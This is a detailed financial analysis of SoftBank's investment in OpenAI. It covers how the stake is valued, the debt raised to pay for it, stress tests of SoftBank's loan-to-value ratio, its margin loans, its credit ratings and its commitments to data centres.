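The fair value of a stake in a listed company is the number of shares held times the closing price. For unlisted companies, SoftBank's funds consider the prices investors paid in recent funding rounds and the market valuations of similar companies, among other things. A large new round gives the clearest evidence, so the value tends to stay the same for months and then jump.

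SoftBank booked a gain on OpenAI of 2.16 trillion yen in July to September 2025 and another of 3.93 trillion yen in January to March 2026, the quarter in which it agreed to the $730 billion valuation. By March 31 the stake was worth $79.6 billion, according to Quartz (2026). That is 10.9 percent of $730 billion, almost exactly the share of OpenAI that SoftBank owned at the time, so SoftBank seems to have valued its existing shares at the new round's price. There was no new price in April to June 2026, and SoftBank recorded no gain or loss on OpenAI.

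More than half of the 2025 gain came from shares SoftBank hadn't bought yet. In March 2025 it had agreed to buy OpenAI shares later at a set price. If the investor in the earlier example had agreed to buy Lab shares at $100 each, and another buyer paid $150 before the investor had paid, the right to buy at $100 would be worth $50 a share. SoftBank booked a gain of 1.18 trillion yen on a right of this kind, some months before it paid the $22.5 billion.

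SoftBank recorded part of that gain in another division before moving the right to Vision Fund 2, so published totals differ. Quartz reports a gain of $42.1 billion for the year to March 2026, which covers only Vision Fund 2. SoftBank's cumulative figure of $45 billion adds about $1.8 billion from the other division and $1.1 billion from the year before.

SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion in OpenAI by September 30, 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). The stake was then worth $99.6 billion, the sum of its $89.6 billion value in June and the $10 billion SoftBank paid in July. October's payment would bring the total to $109.6 billion if it is also recorded at cost. That is 12.9 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in the round that closed in March, so the stake's value is still based on that round's price.

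SoftBank did not set the price alone, since Amazon and Nvidia put $80 billion into the same round, far more than SoftBank did. But both sell to OpenAI, so they had reasons to want it well funded beyond what they thought the shares were worth. OpenAI's struggling round at a $1.25 trillion valuation suggests that $852 billion is cautious, but SoftBank's stake is more than five times the size of that whole round. The Vision Fund briefing says there is no assurance that unrealised investments can be sold at the values it uses. The $109.6 billion figure seems reasonable as an estimate scaled up from what a small slice of the stake would fetch, but SoftBank would probably get less if it had to sell a large part quickly.

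### Cost and value

The $45 billion gain comes entirely from the $34.6 billion SoftBank invested before 2026, which is now worth $79.6 billion. The shares it bought for $30 billion in 2026 are worth what it paid. If OpenAI's valuation fell below $852 billion, those shares would show a loss, but the stake as a whole would still show a profit until the valuation fell to about $500 billion.

The next table assumes that all of SoftBank's OpenAI shares move in line with OpenAI's total value, ignoring any extra protection the preferred shares have.

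| OpenAI's value | Fall | Stake's value ($ billion) | Loss SoftBank would book ($ billion) | Against the $64.6 billion paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | None | 109.6 | None | $45.0 billion ahead |
| About $680 billion | 20% | 87.7 | 21.9 | $23.1 billion ahead |
| About $500 billion | 41% | 64.6 | 45.0 | Even |
| About $340 billion | 60% | 43.8 | 65.8 | $20.8 billion behind |

People often mix up the last two columns. At $500 billion, SoftBank would report a loss of $45 billion without having lost any of the money it put in. The reported loss matters to lenders who watch the value of SoftBank's assets, while the amount paid matters to anyone asking whether the investment was a good one. A percentage fall in value applies to what the stake is worth, not to what SoftBank paid for it, so it is wrong to say that "a 41 percent fall would cost SoftBank $26 billion of its $64.6 billion".

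SoftBank may soon value its stake at a higher price. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, declined in November to discuss the $1.25 trillion round but said there would probably be news in the October to December quarter. At that price, the stake would be worth about $160 billion before allowing for dilution, and OpenAI's valuation would have to fall about 60 percent to reach SoftBank's cost. The break-even valuation would remain about $500 billion, because revaluing the stake involves no new cash.

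SoftBank also can't use this kind of gain to pay interest unless it sells some of the shares or borrows against them. From April to June 2026, the parent company and its main financing subsidiaries paid 336 billion yen in interest, dividends, taxes and similar items, and received only about 100 billion yen in interest and dividends. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), citing Reuters, says SoftBank is relying on its holdings to gain value faster than its debts cost it. From July to September, SoftBank had no gain from OpenAI, wrote off payments on American data-centre equipment, and lost 1.12 trillion yen (about $7 billion).

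### Selling shares to buy shares

SoftBank funded the first part of the stake partly by selling shares in other companies. It sold its entire Nvidia holding for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026) reports that Son also sold shares in T-Mobile, the American phone company, as he moved money into AI.

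At the end of June 2025, SoftBank's T-Mobile stake added 2.2 trillion yen to the value of its holdings, after subtracting money raised against the stake. By March 2026 it added nothing. SoftBank still had 10 million T-Mobile shares in June 2026, worth about $1.7 billion, but it had already been paid for them through prepaid forward contracts, in which a buyer pays upfront for shares delivered later. SoftBank sold another $2 billion of listed shares from April to June 2026.

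These sales helped but raised far less than SoftBank needed. Even if all the Nvidia money had gone toward December's $22.5 billion payment, it would have covered about a quarter of it. SoftBank also now has fewer shares outside Arm that it could sell within days, and a larger stake in OpenAI, whose shares are not publicly traded.

The remainder came mostly from borrowing. The parent company's net debt, before the adjustments it makes for its own borrowing test, rose from 9.4 trillion yen in June 2025 to 16.3 trillion a year later. Part of the increase came from the weaker yen, which raises the yen value of dollar debts, and part paid for Ampere and data-centre equipment. All the borrowed money went through the same accounts, so it can't be matched dollar for dollar with particular purchases, but SoftBank explicitly tied some loans to OpenAI.

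### The $40 billion bridge loan

The first of these was a bridge loan from 2025. SoftBank still owed $5.5 billion on it at the end of March 2026, along with $6.5 billion on another bridge loan that had paid for Ampere. It repaid both between April and June 2026.

By then SoftBank had a much bigger loan. On March 27, 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and MUFG Bank agreed to lend it up to $40 billion, due on March 25, 2027. SoftBank pledged no collateral, so the banks would have only a general claim on the company if it defaulted. More than 30 institutions eventually took part. SoftBank drew $10 billion on the day of its first 2026 payment to OpenAI (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and another $10 billion on the day of the second (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second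 Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Drawn ($ billion) | Repaid ($ billion) | Still owed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 20.0 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| July 1 | 10.0 | | 26.4 |
| July to early September | | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| September 15 | | 25.9 | 0 |

SoftBank drew $20 billion from its new bridge loan in April to June but paid OpenAI only $10 billion. The loan agreement also allowed general corporate uses. In the same quarter SoftBank spent about $6 billion on American power and data-centre assets and repaid the $12 billion of older bridge loans, so the new loan in effect helped to repay the older ones.

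SoftBank repaid the last $25.9 billion of its bridge loans more than six months early (SoftBank Group, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*, 2026). This spared it from having to find the money in March 2027, during a slump in AI shares and only a few months after OpenAI's sales stalled.

### What replaced it

Two loans covered most of the repayment. SoftBank agreed the first, a $10 billion OpenAI-linked loan, in August. The second was a two-year loan of $11.87 billion, which about 20 banks had signed up for by the second week of September. SoftBank had asked for $10 billion. The two loans total $21.9 billion, so about $4 billion of the repayment came from elsewhere. SoftBank also added $5 billion to its margin loan on Arm shares during the quarter and was selling bonds to Japanese savers.

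Those seven-year bonds raised 1 trillion yen, about $6.5 billion. Seo (2026), in *SoftBank Group Corp. Issues Japan's Largest-Ever Corporate Bond*, pointed out that these buyers face a risk because SoftBank's ability to repay them depends on the value of assets such as OpenAI and Arm. Japanese households have about half of their savings in cash and deposits, and SoftBank has been selling them bonds for two decades, so it has a source of funds that most heavily indebted companies lack. Only part of this money was for OpenAI. Tjaardstra (2026), in *SoftBank prices retail bond*, reports that the issue would help fund SoftBank's agreed $5.4 billion purchase of the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company.

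On September 24, nine days after the bridge loan was gone, SoftBank raised $11.1 billion by selling bonds in dollars and euros. It was the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). About $10 billion was in dollars, the bottom of the $10 billion to $20 billion range SoftBank had been considering for a dollar issue earlier that month. The sale came shortly before the October payment to OpenAI, though SoftBank said only that it wanted to keep investing in AI, as KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push* reports.

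Adding up the headline figures counts some of this debt twice. The $30 billion bridge loan, $10 billion OpenAI-linked loan, $11.87 billion bank loan, $6.5 billion of yen bonds and $11.1 billion of dollar and euro bonds total about $69 billion, but SoftBank owed about $39 billion of that at the end of September because the bridge loan no longer existed.

Totals for SoftBank's borrowing differ according to whether they include the bridge loan. Bloomberg counted about $37 billion of bonds and loans that SoftBank had raised in 2026 up to the middle of September. The longer-term loans and bonds that SoftBank and the press had named by then add up to $36.7 billion, so Bloomberg almost certainly left the bridge loan out. SoftBank said that it raised $56.5 billion in July to September alone, a record for one quarter. The known loans and bonds of that quarter come to about $45 billion, or about $55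 billion with the $10 billion that SoftBank drew from the bridge loan in July. SoftBank's figure therefore probably includes both the bridge loan and the borrowing that repaid it, which is legitimate for a total of money raised but does not show how much SoftBank owes.

### The price of more time

SoftBank gained time but paid more to borrow. The increase is clearest in its bonds, because it has sold similar ones at different dates. The 2025 dollar rates below come from FilingReader's *Softbank issues USD and EUR-denominated senior notes* (2025), the 2026 dollar rates from SoftBank Group's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-Denominated Senior Notes* (2026), and the first yen rate from Hyuga and Fukase's *SoftBank's latest yen bond yield highest since 2010*.

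| Bond | Earlier rate | Later rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar notes due 2029 | 6.5% (July 2025) | 7.625% (April 2026) | 1.125 points |
| Dollar notes due 2031 | 6.875% (July 2025) | 8.25% (April 2026) | 1.375 points |
| Seven-year yen bonds for savers | 3.98% (November 2025) | 4.75% (September 2026) | 0.77 points |

The dollar comparison slightly understates the rise in SoftBank's borrowing costs. Notes due in 2029 had about four years to run in July 2025 but only about three in April 2026, and a shorter loan normally costs less. But interest rates were rising generally over this period, especially in Japan, so not all of the increase reflects doubts about SoftBank.

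SoftBank's financing costs have risen much faster than its interest rates. They were 461.9 billion yen in July to September 2026, up from 174.7 billion a year earlier. That quarter's costs were about 60 percent of the total for the whole year to March 2026, which was 771.8 billion yen, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026).

SoftBank reported interest of 265.8 billion yen at the parent company and its financing subsidiaries for April to June 2026, about double the 130.3 billion of a year earlier. Their debt grew by about half over the same year, from 12.3 trillion to 18.8 trillion yen. Annualized interest as a share of quarter-end debt rose from about 4.2 percent to 5.7 percent. The additional debt therefore explains somewhat more of the increase in interest than the higher rate does.

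Multiplying the September quarter's figure by four would not give a reliable estimate of SoftBank's yearly interest bill. The figure covers the whole group, including the phone company and Arm. It may also include one-off charges, because a company that repays a loan early normally writes off the loan's remaining arrangement fees at once. But the quarter included only a few weeks of interest on the term loan and about a week on the dollar and euro bonds. The December quarter will better show the running cost. Even at the June pace, SoftBank was paying over 1 trillion yen a year, or more than $6 billion, to finance assets that mostly pay it no income.

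### What falls due, and when

The next table shows SoftBank's bond repayments from July 2026, as the company set them out in August, with two of September's borrowings added. SoftBank's financial years run from April to March. The schedule assumes SoftBank repays its hybrid bonds, which mix debt and equity, on the first date it is allowed to, though it doesn't have to.

| Year ending March | Bonds due (trillion yen) | Added in September 2026 (trillion yen) |
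|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.56 | |
| 2028 | 0.53 | |
| 2029 | 1.64 | About 1.8 (the two-year bank loan) |
| 2030 | 1.00 | |
| 2031 | 1.60 | |
| 2032 | 2.23 | |
| 2033 | 1.00 | |
| 2034 | 0.09 | 1.0 (the yen bonds for savers) |

This excludes the September dollar and euro bonds, the Arm margin loan and the OpenAI-linked loan, whose lenders can ask for money earlier under some conditions.

SoftBank's debt repayments look manageable for the next year and a half, but not in the year to March 2029, when the two-year loan falls due, around September 2028, along with 1.64 trillion yen of bonds. Together they come to almost 3.5 trillion yen, about $22 billion. SoftBank plans to refinance, as it has before, and by then OpenAI may be listed and the stake easy to borrow against. But OpenAI forecasts that 2028 will also be the first of the three years in which it must pay for most of its computing. If OpenAI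 is struggling to raise money that summer, SoftBank will be asking lenders for a new loan while its largest unlisted asset is falling in value.

SoftBank promises to hold enough cash, including unused credit lines, to cover at least two years of bond repayments. At the end of June it had 2.3 trillion yen, against 1.5 trillion yen of bonds due by June 2028, so it passed easily. But the rule covers only bonds. SoftBank also owed about 2.6 trillion yen on the bridge loan, due in nine months, and including it would have left a shortfall of about 1.8 trillion yen. The bridge loan is gone, but the main loan that replaced it is also a bank loan, so the rule excludes it too. To check whether SoftBank can get through 2028, a lender would need to add about 1.8 trillion yen to the company's own repayment figure.

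## Testing SoftBank against a fall in OpenAI's value

Based on its figures for September 30, 2026, SoftBank could write its OpenAI stake down to nothing and stay within its own debt limit, a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of 25 percent in normal times. This ratio, which compares SoftBank's debt with the value of what it owns, was 15.9 percent. A total loss on OpenAI would have raised it to about 20 percent, or 23 percent counting the $10 billion that SoftBank paid OpenAI in October.

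SoftBank has this much room because of Arm, which made up more than half of its holdings by value. If OpenAI lost half its value and Arm's shares fell 30 percent, SoftBank would reach its limit. Both valuations depend on continued spending on AI, so they could easily fall together. A fall in OpenAI's value could also require SoftBank to raise as much as $10 billion in cash quickly, a risk that the LTV does not reflect.

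### How SoftBank calculates its debt ratio

SoftBank divides its adjusted net debt by the equity value of its holdings. SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026) puts the net debt at 11.30 trillion yen and the holdings at 71.14 trillion yen at the end of September. The difference, 59.84 trillion yen, is the net asset value (NAV).

| Holding, September 30, 2026 | Trillion yen | Share of total |
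|---|---|---|
| Arm, after its margin loan | 38.16 | 54% |
| Vision Fund 2 | 20.07 | 28% |
| Vision Fund 1 | 3.45 | 5% |
| SoftBank Corp., after its margin loan | 3.42 | 5% |
| Latin America funds | 0.96 | 1% |
| Other holdings | 5.07 | 7% |

SoftBank holds its OpenAI stake through Vision Fund 2. At $99.6 billion and SoftBank's exchange rate of 157.35 yen to the dollar, the stake was worth about 15.7 trillion yen, or 22 percent of all SoftBank's holdings. SoftBank Group (2026) notes in its annual report that the calculation is unaudited and excludes any tax SoftBank would owe if it sold.

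Press reports sometimes misstate SoftBank's 25 percent LTV limit. IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026) described it as a share of NAV, but SoftBank divides debt by the value of its holdings before subtracting debt. The gap between the two ratios widens as debt rises. A company with holdings of 100 and debt of 25 has an LTV of 25 percent, but its debt is 33 percent of its NAV.

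The limit is also a policy rather than a term of SoftBank's debts. Goto, the finance chief, said in February that it was not a strict covenant, meaning a promise that lenders can enforce. The only covenant in SoftBank Group's *Issuance of the 68th and 69th Unsecured Straight Corporate Bonds* (2026) is a negative pledge, which restricts the collateral SoftBank can give to others. An LTV above 25 or even 35 percent would therefore not allow holders of those bonds to demand their money back. A breach would still matter because SoftBank relies on new loans to repay old ones, and it has told lenders for years that it will respect the limit.

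### Debt that the ratio leaves out

The whole SoftBank group had net debt of 25.04 trillion yen at the end of September, and the loan-to-value (LTV) ratio includes less than half of that debt.

| Left out, wholly or partly | Trillion yen | How SoftBank treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Net debt of Arm, SoftBank Corp., the funds and other self-financing businesses | 6.48 | Excludes it |
| Margin loan on Arm shares | 3.90 | Subtracts it from Arm's value and from debt |
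| Margin loan on SoftBank Corp. shares | 1.20 | Subtracts it from SoftBank Corp.'s value and from debt |
| Prepaid forward contracts on T-Mobile shares | 0.26 | Subtracts them from both sides |
| Prepaid forward contracts on Intel shares | No separate figure | Subtracts them from both sides |
| Hybrid bonds and loans | No separate figure | Counts half as debt |
| Project loans without recourse | No separate figure | Excludes them |

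It makes sense to exclude the subsidiaries' debts. Investors already allow for SoftBank Corp.'s borrowing when they price its shares, so adding that borrowing to SoftBank Group's would count it twice.

Excluding the margin loans is harder to justify. Suppose an investor has $100 of shares with a $20 loan against them, plus $80 of other assets and $20 of ordinary debt. SoftBank's method would subtract the share loan from both debt and assets and report 20 ÷ 160, or 12.5 percent. Counting all debt and assets gives 40 ÷ 180, or 22 percent. SoftBank's method is right for an investor who would let the lender take the shares. But SoftBank would be very unlikely to give up Arm to save $25 billion, so it would probably find the cash, and its ordinary debt would rise.

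S&P makes its own adjustments to debt and asset values when it rates SoftBank, so its ratio may differ from the company's. A lender can approximate a stricter ratio by adding the two margin loans back to the numerator and denominator, which gives 16.40 ÷ 76.24, or 21.5 percent, instead of 15.9 percent. SoftBank's published adjustments also imply that the Intel contracts and the uncounted half of the hybrids total roughly 3.5 trillion yen. Including them would raise the ratio to about 25 percent. SoftBank set its limit for the narrower measure, so these higher ratios do not breach it, but they better reflect how much SoftBank has borrowed.

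SoftBank counts the OpenAI-linked loan in its net debt because the parent company guarantees it. It plans to exclude loans for data centres and power plants. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* (2026), a message from Goto, says that project lenders will have no recourse to the parent and that SoftBank's risk will "in principle" be limited to the equity it invests. Any guarantee the parent gave to a project would weaken the case for excluding that project's loans.

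### The formula, and a check on December 2025

A fall in OpenAI's value shrinks SoftBank's holdings and leaves its debt unchanged. The new ratio is

new LTV = L ÷ (1 − w × f)

where L is the current LTV, w is OpenAI's share of total holdings and f is the fall in its value, with 1 meaning a total loss. If L is 20 percent, w is 25 percent and OpenAI halves, holdings shrink by an eighth and the LTV rises to 20 ÷ 0.875, or 22.9 percent.

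SoftBank's LTV rose from 16.5 to 20.6 percent in the last three months of 2025, according to Argaam's *SoftBank posts fourth straight quarterly profit*, as it borrowed to buy OpenAI shares. IFR put OpenAI at about 27 percent of NAV. NAV was 79.4 percent of holdings, so OpenAI was about 21 percent of holdings. If the OpenAI stake had become worthless, the LTV would have risen to 20.6 ÷ 0.786, or about 26 percent. That is above SoftBank's normal limit but well under the 35 percent it allows itself in an emergency.

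The next table repeats the test for September 30, 2026, and again with the October payment added to both debt and holdings.

| Fall in OpenAI's value | LTV on September 30 figures | LTV after the October payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| 41% (SoftBank's break-even) | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| 60% | 18.3% | 20.6% |
| 100% | 20.4% | 23.2% |

SoftBank passes the test in every row of the table. The table slightly overstates the damage because it gives SoftBank the whole loss, although a company controlled by Masayoshi Son has a minority interest in the fund. On the other hand, it could understate the damage because it assumes that SoftBank puts no more money into OpenAI. With $64.6 billion at stake, SoftBank might well put in more to keep OpenAI going, which would add to its debt when OpenAI's value had already fallen.

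SoftBank passes this test more comfortably than it would have in December 2025. Its net debt has since risen by about 40 percent, from roughly 8 trillion yen to 11.3 trillion, but the value of its holdings has risen by more than 80 percent, mostly because Arm's shares soared.

### When Arm falls too

The Arm calculation has to use the full value of the shares, 42.06 trillion yen, because the margin loan doesn't shrink when the share price drops. The table below includes the October payment.

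| | OpenAI unchanged | OpenAI down 50% | OpenAI worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm unchanged | 17.7% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Arm down 25% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 28.6% |
| Arm down 50% | 24.9% | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| Arm down 75% | 31.3% | 39.6% | 53.8% |

Halving Arm's share price would raise the ratio more than OpenAI's value falling to zero. If OpenAI's value didn't change, Arm's shares would have to fall about 50 percent to raise the ratio to 25 percent, and about 85 percent to raise it to 35 percent. If OpenAI lost half its value, Arm's shares would have to fall 30 and 65 percent, respectively, to reach the same levels.

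Falls of that size are plausible for SoftBank's holdings. In SoftBank Group's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026), held in early August, Goto reported a record NAV of 72.3 trillion yen at the end of June and estimated that it had since dropped to about 58.3 trillion. That loss of about 14 trillion yen in little more than a month was almost equal to the value of SoftBank's entire OpenAI stake. Goto also called June's LTV of 13 percent "a very safe level or even too safe" and suggested SoftBank might need to invest more. By the end of September the ratio was almost three percentage points higher, mostly because the holdings had lost value.

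AI shares then fell much further. SoftBank's shares dropped 15 percent on November 25 to 2,692 yen, their lowest since July 2025, after Arm's shares fell overnight, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026). They had been at 6,430 yen at the end of September.

SoftBank's market value gives a rough idea of what this did to the LTV. In September the stock market valued SoftBank at about 61 percent of its NAV. If that fraction was the same in late November, the NAV had shrunk to about 25 trillion yen and the LTV had risen to about 34 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because with OpenAI's valuation unchanged, it would have required Arm to lose more than 80 percent of its value in eight weeks. More likely, the fraction had also fallen, perhaps because investors doubted OpenAI's $852 billion valuation or worried about the debt. But unless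 it had fallen below 40 percent, SoftBank was already over its 25 percent LTV limit.

Readers can check this from Arm's share price before SoftBank publishes its next accounts. Each 10 percent fall in Arm's shares from their September 30 price reduces the value of SoftBank's holdings by about 4.2 trillion yen. If Arm is trading at less than half that price, SoftBank has exceeded its normal limit even if OpenAI's valuation has not changed.

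### How SoftBank got a loan on OpenAI shares

SoftBank spent four months persuading banks to lend against its OpenAI shares. In April 2026 it asked for a $10 billion margin loan secured on them, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* (2026). The loan would have been about 9 percent of the stake's value on paper, which would be very cautious for an ordinary margin loan.

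The banks could not tell what SoftBank's OpenAI shares would fetch. When SoftBank borrowed $8 billion against its shares in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in 2018, ten banks took part and charged 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Alibaba's shares traded in New York, so the banks could have sold them the next morning if SoftBank had defaulted, as The Next Web pointed out. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that prices discussed in private trades after the March funding round were mostly below the $852 billion valuation, and that some trading venues had about five sellers for every buyer.

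SoftBank cut its request to $6 billion that month. The talks still stalled in June, and SoftBank began to consider other ways to raise the money while leaving open a return to the loan, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *سوفت بنك" تفشل في اقتراض 6 مليارات دولار* (2026). SoftBank's shares fell 8.33 percent in Tokyo on June 10, according to BFM Bourse's *Des impairs autour d'un méga-prêt gagé sur des actions OpenAI* (2026). The banks' reluctance to lend even a small fraction of the stake's value seems to have made SoftBank's investors doubt the value of the whole stake.

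By the start of July, SoftBank had revived its request for a $10 billion loan by offering to cover any shortfall itself, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. SoftBank disclosed in early August that it had borrowed the money.

Under the final terms, the collateral is a cash account belonging to the borrower, according to Singh. Many reports suggest otherwise, and Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) described the OpenAI stake as the collateral. A large fall in the value of the OpenAI shares can still lead to a demand for more cash or early repayment.

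The guarantee moved most of the risk from the banks to SoftBank. Under the original proposal, if OpenAI had collapsed, the lenders would have been left with only the shares. Now they can claim on SoftBank, and would lose money only if SoftBank could not pay. A fall in OpenAI's value would therefore reduce the value of SoftBank's shares and also require SoftBank, as the borrower, to produce cash.

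Meeting that demand would not change the LTV. If SoftBank used $10 billion of its cash to repay the loan, debt and cash would fall by the same amount, leaving net debt unchanged. But the repayment would have taken about 1.6 trillion of the 2.3 trillion yen SoftBank held in June. The rest would have covered less than half of the next two years' bond repayments, so SoftBank would have broken its two-year cash rule.

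The size of the fall that would trigger this is not public, nor is the banks' method for pricing OpenAI while it is unlisted. SoftBank's investors are hoping for a listing, but that would also expose this loan to daily falls in the market.

### The loans against Arm and SoftBank Corp.

The margin loan on Arm is two and a half times as large and much safer for its lenders. In September Arm shares backed a $25 billion loan facility, according to Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI* (2026), and SoftBank subtracts almost exactly that amount, 3.90 trillion yen, from Arm's value. The amount subtracted was about 9 percent of the value of SoftBank's Arm shares.

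Part of this borrowing funded SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg in October 2025 that a new $5 billion loan backed by Arm shares would fund that year's investment (*SoftBank Seeks $5 Billion Margin Loan Backed by Arm Stock*, 2025). In the last three months of 2025, SoftBank raised another $9.1 billion by pledging more shares in Arm and SoftBank Corp., IFR reported. The loan backed by SoftBank Corp. shares stood at 1.20 trillion yen in September 2026, about 26 percent of the value of SoftBank's stake in the phone company.

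How far the shares can fall before lenders ask for cash depends on the trigger and on how many shares SoftBank has pledged. Under a hypothetical trigger, for example, lenders could demand cash when a loan exceeds 40 percent of the value of the pledged shares.

| Loan | Shares pledged (assumed) | Fall that would trigger a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 3.90 trillion yen | All of SoftBank's stake | 77% |
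| Arm, 3.90 trillion yen | Half of SoftBank's stake | 54% |
| SoftBank Corp., 1.20 trillion yen | All of SoftBank's stake | 35% |

In the middle case, SoftBank could meet the demand by pledging more Arm shares instead of paying cash. The SoftBank Corp. loan has less room, but because the carrier's income comes from Japanese phone bills, a crisis at OpenAI would probably have little effect on its share price.

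The Arm loan therefore seems unlikely to be the first to cause trouble. It would become dangerous if SoftBank kept borrowing more on it to meet other demands, because every extra dollar brings the trigger closer. Forced selling would also be unusually damaging, because SoftBank owns most of Arm and so relatively few shares trade in an ordinary week. A bank trying to sell billions of dollars' worth would push down the price of the rest.

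### Would SoftBank sell in time?

Goto defends SoftBank's borrowing by arguing that the company can control its debt even though it cannot control markets. If the LTV is at risk of rising too far, SoftBank can sell assets, borrow against them, or issue hybrid bonds, half of which count as equity. It arranges a bridge loan for a large investment only after discussing with its banks how it will replace the loan. It expects its investments to earn more than the interest on its debt, as Alibaba and Arm did.

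SoftBank has a good record of raising money. In the year to March 2026 it invested $44 billion and raised $49.6 billion by selling holdings and issuing bonds, in addition to $15 billion of bridge loans. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks offered more than SoftBank had asked for on September's two-year loan, which became public just after its shares had plunged. The banks, which see SoftBank's books, were more willing to lend to it than stock-market investors were to hold its shares.

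Semafor's reading of SoftBank's filings weakens that evidence. It found that many of the banks behind the OpenAI-linked loan had also lent SoftBank money to buy some of the OpenAI shares. A bank that already has a large loan to SoftBank has reason to help it refinance, so it is willing to lend again partly to protect itself. Such banks may also reach their limits on lending to one customer, and SoftBank would then need new lenders at a bad time.

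IFR points out that SoftBank marked up its OpenAI stake by $4.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which raised the value of its holdings and eased the pressure on its limit as its borrowing moved towards it. A higher valuation makes room for more debt, and the debt remains if the valuation turns out to be wrong. This point is more useful than the criticism of Son by a former employee, who told IFR that he is "a gambler" and that the investments involve little financial rigour. That is one unnamed person's opinion, and SoftBank has stayed under its limit every quarter so far.

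By October 22, SoftBank's market value had halved from its peak. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) attributed the fall to higher borrowing costs, the risks of funding investments with debt, and stronger competition in AI.

SoftBank's past conduct suggests it sells assets when it has to. In March 2020, as markets collapsed at the start of the pandemic, it announced it would raise up to 4.5 trillion yen from its assets to buy back shares and reduce debt. It met that target in about six months by selling shares in T-Mobile and SoftBank Corp. and raising money against its Alibaba stake.

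In the next, slower downturn, SoftBank lost 3.4 trillion yen on its investments in the year to March 2022 and another 0.8 trillion the year after, according to SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026). It cut back sharply on new investments, and in August 2022 it decided to settle prepaid forward contracts early by handing over a large block of Alibaba shares. That reduced its stake in Alibaba from about 24 percent to under 15 percent.

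On both occasions SoftBank had a very large holding in a profitable, listed company whose share price did not depend on the same things as SoftBank's riskiest investments. It has since sold its Alibaba shares. In 2020 it used a large part of the proceeds from its sales to reduce debt. Late in 2025 it raised $10.1 billion from sales that included its last shares in the phone company Deutsche Telekom, and used the money to buy more of OpenAI. SoftBank would now have to rely on Arm as it once relied on Alibaba, but Arm's share price falls when investors lose faith in AI.

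In the stress table, the LTV would be 37.4 percent if OpenAI became worthless and Arm lost half its value. SoftBank would have to sell about 1.3 trillion yen ($8 billion) of assets and repay debt to get back to 35 percent. Getting back to 25 percent would take about 5.7 trillion yen ($36 billion) of sales, which is more than the 2020 target and would have to come from a much smaller portfolio. SoftBank's shares in the phone company, net of the loan, and its other holdings were together worth 8.5 trillion yen in September, but some of those are unlisted, so in practice it would have to sell Arm shares.

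Goto has said that SoftBank prefers borrowing against its holdings to selling them, because selling gives up any later gains. This worked well while Arm's share price was rising. In a long decline, SoftBank would end up delaying sales until prices were lower. Lenders would be better protected if it sold some Arm shares while its LTV was still under 25 percent.

### What the rating agencies made of it

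S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. In spring 2026 it lowered the outlook, its view of where the rating may go next, to negative. According to The Next Web, S&P was concerned that SoftBank's exposure to OpenAI could damage its liquidity and asset quality. On July 16 S&P returned the outlook to stable and left the rating unchanged, as Eastmoney's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026) reported.

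The change came soon after SoftBank's best quarter-end on record, when its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was 13 percent. SoftBank has since repaid its bridge loan, but it has also guaranteed the OpenAI-linked loan, Arm's share price has fallen, and OpenAI's sales have stalled. A return to a negative outlook would not be surprising if the December LTV is above 25 percent.

Japan Credit Rating Agency gave the bonds SoftBank issued in August an A, five steps above S&P's rating. Japanese agencies commonly rate Japanese companies higher than S&P does, but the A still matters a great deal to SoftBank because it sells so many bonds in Japan. When SoftBank was under pressure in March 2020, Moody's cut SoftBank's rating by two steps, two days after the company announced its asset sales. SoftBank objected and asked Moody's to withdraw its ratings altogether.

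## Counting SoftBank's commitments to data centres and power

SoftBank has spent at least $13 billion on American power equipment and on companies that build or own data centres. Its subsidiary SB Energy plans to spend about $176 billion more over roughly six years, almost all of it on buildings for OpenAI. SoftBank wants the projects to borrow most of that money without a guarantee from the parent company. If that works, a default by OpenAI would cost SoftBank what it had invested in the projects, and the lenders would bear the remaining losses.

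In the September 2026 quarter, SoftBank booked a $3.73 billion loss on generating equipment it had rushed to order for this plan, even though no tenant had missed a payment.

### The sites

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought the data-centre builder Studio 151. In June 2026 it was running about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and batteries in California and Texas but no data centres, according to Latitude Media's (2026) report on SB Energy's filings to list its shares.

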